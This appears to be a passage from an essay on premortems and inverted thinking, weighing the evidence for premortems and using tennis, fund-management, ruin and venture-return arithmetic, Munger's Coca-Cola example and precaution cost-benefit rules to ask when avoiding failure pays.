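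The most important question about premortems is whether they make plans succeed more often, and it has the least evidence. The most direct evidence comes from a study of 52 army cadets, who worked in teams on six short field exercises. They used a quick version of the premortem for half of the exercises and their usual method of checking plans for the other half. *Premortem light* reports that with the premortem, the teams made better plans, made fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach and took no longer overall.

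This design compares each team with itself, so differences in ability between teams matter less. It also counts mistakes in carrying out a plan, whereas most other trials measure only opinions about the plan. But a field exercise gives results almost immediately, and the cadets could see most of what might go wrong. A company planning a two-year project has to foresee a change of chief executive or a new regulation, and has much more time to forget its list.

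Other evidence is less encouraging. Gandhi and colleagues let people improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction, and those who had done a premortem did no more to improve them than the others. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students who had to consider alternative diagnoses did not become more accurate. They changed correct answers to wrong ones about as often as they corrected mistakes. Guided reflection is not a premortem, but planners may likewise drop a sound part of a plan because they can imagine it failing.

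The endorsements are mostly opinions. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called the premortem a "low-cost, high-payoff kind of thing". His "guess" was that it would lead to useful adjustments rather than abandoned plans. Reports from satisfied users are also weak evidence. Only 57% of the lawyers achieved the goals they had stated in advance, yet 66% later said that they had succeeded. A team that likes premortems could easily overrate its projects in the same way unless it writes down its goals beforehand.

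A convincing trial would randomly assign real projects to a premortem or an ordinary review and compare how they turned out. It would need about 390 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 40%. By comparison, Savannah River's review covered 39 premortems in almost eight years.

Without such a trial, the case for a premortem rests largely on how little time it takes. A three-hour premortem with a team of eight uses 24 hours of working time, which is little compared with what the team would lose by discovering late that its software will not run on the laptops it was written for. Premortems can be riskier in politics. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used them in the US government, warn that news of one may leak and undermine support for a strategy. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.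 This makes it harder to return to the list later to check for early signs of trouble, and Klein counts alertness to such signs among the benefits of a premortem. They also warn that participants may use the exercise to water a plan down until it has very little risk and little or no upside.

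## When avoiding failure pays and when it costs more than it saves

Weakening a plan to make it safer can make sense in activities where mistakes account for most of the difference between doing well and doing badly, because the person who makes the fewest usually wins. It can be a mistake where a few large successes make up for everything else, because someone who avoids every likely failure will probably miss those successes.

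### Games that errors decide

In a tennis book for ordinary players, the scientist Simon Ramo argued that experts and amateurs play different games. To test this, he counted how many points players won with good shots and how many they lost through errors. *The Loser's Game*, the opening chapter of a book by the investment consultant Charles Ellis, reports that good shots decided about 80% of the points in expert tennis, while errors decided about 80% in amateur tennis. Morningstar's *Whoever makes the fewest mistakes wins* repeats Ramo's advice to amateurs, which is to aim well inside the lines, hit higher over the net, and not serve so hard that they double-fault.

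Suppose two equally good amateurs play 100 points, and each makes 40 errors and hits 10 winning shots. If one plays more safely and makes ten fewer errors, those ten rallies continue, and she can expect to win about half of them. She now wins 55 points to her opponent's 45, which is enough to win about 62% of games. To gain as much by attacking, she would have to double her winning shots without making more errors. Now suppose two experts each make 10 errors and hit 40 winning shots. One of them could gain the same five points by hitting a quarter more winning shots, but to gain them by playing safely, she would have to eliminate all her errors.

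The advice also depends on the opponent. A soft, high ball works against an amateur who will soon miss, but an expert would return it out of your reach.

In *The Loser's Game*, first published in 1975, Ellis (1995) argued that fund management had become a game that managers win "by avoiding mistakes rather than by positive achievement". According to Visible Investing's *Charlie Ellis On Playing "The Loser's Game"* (2007), 85% of institutional investors had done worse than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the previous ten years. A later book chapter reports that about 60% of mutual funds fall short of their benchmarks over one year, 70% over ten years and 80% over twenty.

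Fund managers lose for a different reason than weekend tennis players do. In the 1960s, individuals did 90% of public trading, and professionals could profit from their mistakes. Institutions now do more than 95% of trading on exchanges, so professionals mostly trade with each other. As a group, they earn roughly what the market earns, minus their costs. Ellis wants investors to avoid the mistake of paying managers to try to beat the market, since most fail, and he suggests index funds, which copy the market.

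The chapter puts a typical fund's costs at 3.25% a year: 1% to buy shares, 1% to sell them and 1.25% in fees. That total would be right if the fund replaced all its shares every year, but the chapter's own figure is 80%, which brings the total to 2.85%. Even at 2.85%, if the market returns 7% a year, $100 grows to only about $226 in twenty years, compared with about $387 without costs.

### Ruin

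Avoiding failure matters most when recovery is impossible. A gambler with a 1% chance of ruin in each round has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 rounds. To raise that chance to 90%, she would have to reduce the risk in each round to about one in 950.

Smaller losses are also harder to recover from than they look, because less money is left to grow. Someone who loses a fraction L of her money needs a gain of L/(1 − L) on the rest to recover it. A 10% loss needs a gain of about 11%, a 50% loss needs a 100% gain, and a 90% loss needs a 900% gain.

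A bet can be favourable on average and still ruin nearly everyone who keeps taking it. Suppose a bet is equally likely to add 60% to the stake or take away 50%, for an average gain of 5%. Someone who stakes everything each time and has one win and one loss is left with 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of her money. After 50 wins and 50 losses, she has almost nothing. She can avoid this without refusing the bet by staking less. If she stakes only a quarter of her money each time, a win adds 15% and a loss takes 12.5%, and the same 100 rounds leave her more than a third richer.

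Munger's advice on life was often about avoiding ruin. According to Stripe Press, when a young shareholder asked at Berkshire's 2004 annual meeting how to succeed, Munger answered, "Don't do cocaine. Don't race trains. And avoid AIDS situations." Each of these risks can kill. In a 1996 talk at Stanford Law School, he described a slower route to ruin, in which people keep putting money into a failing project because they cannot bear to write it off.

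### When a few successes pay for everything

Suppose an investor can back 100 ventures at a cost of 1 each. One will pay 200 and the rest nothing, so backing them all returns 2 for every 1 invested. She then adopts a screen that removes half of the 99 failures but has a 60% chance of removing the winner. Her expected payout falls from 200 to 80. She now backs about 50 ventures, so her expected return falls to about 1.6 for every 1 invested.

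| Chance that the screen removes the winner | Expected return per 1 staked | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 2.0 | 100 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 30 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 130 |

A screen that removes half the duds improves the return per unit only if it has less than a 50% chance of removing the winner. If the investor has no other use for the money she saves, that chance must be below about 25% for the screen to increase her total profit.

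The investor would find it hard to notice that her screen was harmful. Nearly 99% of the ventures that the 60% screen rejects are duds, so almost every time she checks on a venture she turned down, she will see that it failed. But each dud she rejects saves her only 1, while rejecting the winner costs her 199. With these payoffs, a venture is worth backing if its chance of being the winner is better than one in 200, even if it will almost certainly fail.

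A screen based on past failures might well remove a winner, because unusual successes can look like failures at the start. Munger asked how Sam Walton, "a guy in Bentonville, Arkansas, with no money", had overtaken the huge retailer Sears, Roebuck. Most people listing the ways a shop could fail would have included having no money and a giant competitor.

Share returns are nearly as lopsided as those in this example. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) examined 29,754 American shares from 1926 to 2025. The average share returned more than 30,000% over its life on the market, but the median share lost 6.9%. He also calculated how much more wealth each firm had created for its shareholders than Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) would have. The net total was $91 trillion, and 46 of the 29,081 firms accounted for half of it.

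About 59% of the firms did worse for their shareholders than Treasury bills, with a combined shortfall of $10.67 trillion. Avoiding all of these firms would have raised shareholders' collective net gain by about 12%, while missing only the best 46 firms would have halved it. The pattern extends beyond the United States. In *Long-Term Shareholder Returns*, Bessembinder, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied more than 64,000 shares around the world and found that the best 2.4% accounted for all the net wealth created over about thirty years.

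These figures are a reason to own everything rather than try to pick winners. Bessembinder warns in *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026) that identifying such shares in hindsight is very different from identifying them in advance. An index fund holds the winners without anyone having to recognise them, and it avoids most of the costs that Ellis complained about. Its owner avoids one kind of failure, overpaying for management, without excluding any successes.

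Long survival also contributed to the largest gains. The 30 stocks with the highest total returns had a median return of only about 13% a year, but they had been on the market for an average of 94 years. A company that went bankrupt after ten good years could not have been among them.

Investors who know that a few ventures pay for the rest can still lose money by backing many of them. In a 2006 note on one of his talks, Munger wrote that envy of successful venture capital investors such as Stanford had drawn about $90 billion into poor imitations. He thought latecomers might have lost as much as $45 billion of it. In the example of the 100 ventures, the latecomers had paid for the duds without access to the winner.

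### Mistakes of omission

A list of ways to lose money usually leaves out the good investments an investor failed to make. Yet Munger considered these missed investments Berkshire's worst mistakes. GuruFocus quotes him telling shareholders in 2001 that they "don't show up in our figures", because the accounts record losses only on what a company bought. In GuruFocus' *The more hard lessons you can learn vicariously*, he puts the cost in the billions and says the mistake can be made either by doing nothing, which Buffett calls sucking his thumb, or by buying a tiny amount, as if with an eyedropper.

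In his 1989 letter to shareholders, quoted in GuruFocus' *Buffett's Mistakes From Berkshire's First 25 Years*, Buffett regretted missing large investments that he was "fully capable of understanding", but not great ones that he could not have understood. If he had counted every missed opportunity as a mistake, the list would have been endless, since every investor misses nearly all of them.

Memory can exaggerate how much an investor has missed by being cautious. He easily remembers a share he turned down that later rose a hundredfold, but he may forget twenty others that he turned down for the same reason and that collapsed. To judge whether he had been too cautious, he would need a record, made at the time, of everything he had considered.

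Missing a gain is also much easier to survive than losing everything, because an investor who misses a winner still has money to invest in the next one. According to CNN Money (1990), Berkshire's net worth per share grew 23.8% a year over the 25 years in which Buffett made these mistakes.

Inversion can cover omissions if the investor counts them as failures. Asking "How could we miss a great business that we understand?" might produce answers such as waiting for a slightly lower price or buying too little. But avoiding missed winners conflicts with avoiding losses, and an investor who tries to do both still has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

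Delay can also make an ordinary mistake worse. Fortune (2025) reports that Buffett, in his latest letter, called slowness to correct mistakes "the cardinal sin" and used Munger's term for it, "thumb-sucking". Listing possible failures before a purchase helps with this only if someone returns to the list afterwards.

### How Munger invested

Munger used questions about failure to reject investments. When he and Buffett considered buying a company, they asked "What can go wrong?", whether they could trust the managers, and whether the purchase could harm their reputation. Commoncog quotes Buffett as saying that if they could think of very much that could go wrong, they forgot about the business. Munger sorted investments into three baskets: yes, no, and too tough to understand. He put many technology and pharmaceutical companies straight into the last one.

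Munger once turned down a product he admired. Some inventors brought a better police helmet to a company in which he and a friend had a large stake. Munger wanted the police to have the helmet, but he expected that anyone injured while wearing one would sue a rich manufacturer, so the company told the inventors to find somebody else to make it. The company gave up any profit from the helmets to avoid the risk of very large claims. Another manufacturer would have to take on that risk, and an injured officer might recover less from a poorer one.

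Berkshire got rich from a few very good investments, not from these refusals. Munger told business students in 1994 that its ten best insights accounted for most of its billions. In its early years, Berkshire made perhaps $200 million or $300 million by buying ordinary companies very cheaply, but "the great bulk of the money" came from great businesses. One was The Washington Post, which it bought in the early 1970s for about a fifth of what a private owner would have paid. By 1994 the investment had risen about fiftyfold.

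Munger thought investors should wait for good opportunities and then bet heavily, and he considered three companies enough diversification. Buffett likewise told students they would do better if they could make only 20 investments in their lives.

An investor who rejects most opportunities and bets heavily on a few can succeed even after rejecting many winners. The investor with the 100 ventures cannot tell which of those that pass her screen will succeed, so her result depends on keeping the one winner. Someone who can recognise a winner needs only a few winners to pass the screen. Munger said he and Buffett found one or two good opportunities a year, and compared their approach to looking for one-foot fences to step over instead of seven-foot fences to leap.

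Their screen also made them miss large gains. In the 1990s Munger avoided technology because he believed that he and Buffett had no advantage in it, though he told the students that others might reasonably choose differently. The five firms that have created the most wealth for American shareholders are Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which together account for 21.4% of Bessembinder's $91 trillion. Berkshire later bought a large stake in Apple.

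Berkshire's record is also weak evidence that concentrated betting is safe, because the public seldom hears from investors who put everything into three companies and lost. Munger himself acknowledged some of the dangers. He recalled that investors had once paid 50 to 70 times earnings for obviously great companies, with disastrous results, and he advised people who would be miserable if they lost money to invest more conservatively.

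### Coca-Cola, forwards and backwards

Munger recommended reasoning in both directions and compared this to playing bridge. A player who needs nine of the thirteen tricks asks how to win nine, then what could make her lose more than four.

Charlie Munger's longest worked example is an imaginary business pitch from his 1996 talk "Practical Thought About Practical Thought?". In 1884, a rich man in Atlanta named Glotz offers $2 million for half of a new soft-drink company, which must use the name Coca-Cola. The other half will go to whoever has the best plan for making the company worth $2 trillion by 2034.

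Munger begins with the decisions he considers obvious. The company needs a protected trademark, since no ordinary drink could become so valuable, and it must expand from Atlanta to the rest of the country and then the world. Next he works out what the target requires:

1. By 2034 there will be about 8 billion people, each needing eight 8-ounce servings of water a day.
2. If flavoured drinks replace a quarter of this water and Coca-Cola has half of that market, it will sell about 2.92 trillion servings a year.
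3. At a profit of 4 cents a serving, it will earn about $117 billion a year, enough to make a growing company worth $2 trillion.
4. The world's spending power for drinks should grow at least fortyfold in 150 years, so the equivalent profit in 1884 is a tenth of a cent.

Munger then switches from working backwards to reasoning forwards about how to sell so much. The drink should be cold, sweet and mildly stimulating, so that people want another. Advertising should link it with things they already like, and the drink should be on sale everywhere, so that they rarely try a competitor's.

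Munger waits until the end to ask, as a "final reality check", what the company must avoid. He lists an aftertaste that stops people from drinking more, losing half the trademark, other people's envy, and any large, sudden change of flavour once the drink is popular.

A company that bottled plain water under a well-protected name could avoid all four failures and never come close to $2 trillion. Munger had already made his plan by other means, and the list helped him protect it, because a successful drink could still fail in these ways. But nothing in the list suggests that the drink should be cold or contain caffeine.

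The exercise does not show that inversion would have revealed these dangers in 1884. Glotz and his visitors are supposed to know nothing about later events. But Munger knew that the real company had lost half of its trademark, which allowed other firms to sell "colas", and that customers had rejected New Coke, its change of flavour, in the 1980s.

The real company's history also shows that a business can make some of the mistakes on the list and still succeed. Besides losing half its trademark, it gave bottlers permanent contracts at fixed syrup prices, which Munger's plan had ruled out. It was still worth about $125 billion when he spoke, because the product's appeal outweighed these errors.

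### What a precaution is worth

A simple rule for deciding whether to take a precaution is to compare its cost with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost < reduction in the probability of failure × loss from failure

Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding think there is a 20% chance of rain, which would waste $10,000. The expected loss is $2,000, so a tent that removes the whole risk is worth hiring for $1,500. If guests would still get wet on the way in and the tent would prevent only 70% of the loss, it is worth $1,400, which is less than it costs.

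The couple should compare each new precaution with the risk that remains once the others are in place. Reserving a hall for $1,500 would also be worthwhile if they had no tent, but it adds nothing once they have a tent that removes the whole risk of rain. People who consider each item on a list of failures separately can easily pay several times to prevent the same loss.

The case against a precaution should include any success it might prevent, as well as the money and time it takes. Refusing to invest in one of the 100 ventures avoids a 99% chance of losing 1, an expected loss of 0.99, but gives up a 1% chance of gaining 199, an expected gain of 1.99, so an investor who counts only the avoided loss will refuse every time.

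The rule of buying protection only when it costs less than the expected loss fails when the loss would be ruinous. If a $300,000 house has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is $300 a year, so by the rule its owner should refuse insurance that costs $500. But if the house is most of what she owns, she may sensibly pay the extra $200 to avoid a loss from which she could not recover. A company with 10,000 such houses can follow the rule because it can expect about ten fires a year and pay for them out of its income.

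The rule is also unreliable when nobody knows the probability. If the chance of a fire were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the expected loss would be $30, and few owners have enough experience of fires to know which probability is right. Failures missing from the list have no estimate at all, so the rule can't determine how much to keep in reserve for them.

A person can also apply the rule correctly and still harm others if she counts only her own losses. The helmet company's refusal may have made sense for its owners, but a full calculation would include the injuries that better helmets might prevent and any delay in finding another manufacturer.

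### Precautions that cause failures

Some precautions introduce new dangers, as the second valve in NASA's example did by adding another part that could fail to shut. A precaution's net benefit is the expected loss it prevents, minus its cost and the expected loss from any new failure. For example, a lock that needs a key on both sides of the door might cut the yearly chance of a $5,000 burglary from 2% to 1%, saving an expected $50 a year. But it might also add a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that somebody dies because they cannot get out during a fire. If the household values preventing such a death at $10 million, that risk adds an expected loss of $100 a year, so the household would be better off without the lock even if it were free.

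Munger knew two doctors who went without malpractice insurance because they found it too expensive. They divorced their wives and transferred most of their property to them, so that patients who sued couldn't take it. This protected the transferred property but left the doctors dependent on their former wives' goodwill.

Avoiding tax can also help or harm investors, depending on how they do it. Munger calculated that an investment growing at 15% a year for 30 years returns 13.3% a year after a single 35% tax at the end, but only 9.75% if the owner pays the tax every year. An initial $100 would grow to about $4,300 in the first case and $1,600 in the second. An investor can defer the tax simply by holding on to good shares. But Munger also called trying too hard to minimise taxes "one of the great standard causes of really dumb mistakes", and advised against ever buying a tax shelter. Someone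 who concentrates on avoiding tax may accept an investment that loses more than the tax would have cost.

Munger made a more contentious argument against paying workers for stress at work. He accepted that stress could be real but thought such payments were so easy to claim dishonestly that they did more harm than good. As an example of fraud in workers' compensation, he described a friend's Texas factory where insurance premiums had risen above 10% of payroll. The friend moved the work to Utah, and premiums fell to 2%. One factory is little evidence for abolishing a kind of compensation, and Munger did not estimate how many people with real injuries would go unpaid. A legislature would need figures for both the false claims it would pay if it kept the compensation and the genuine ones it would refuse if it abolished it.
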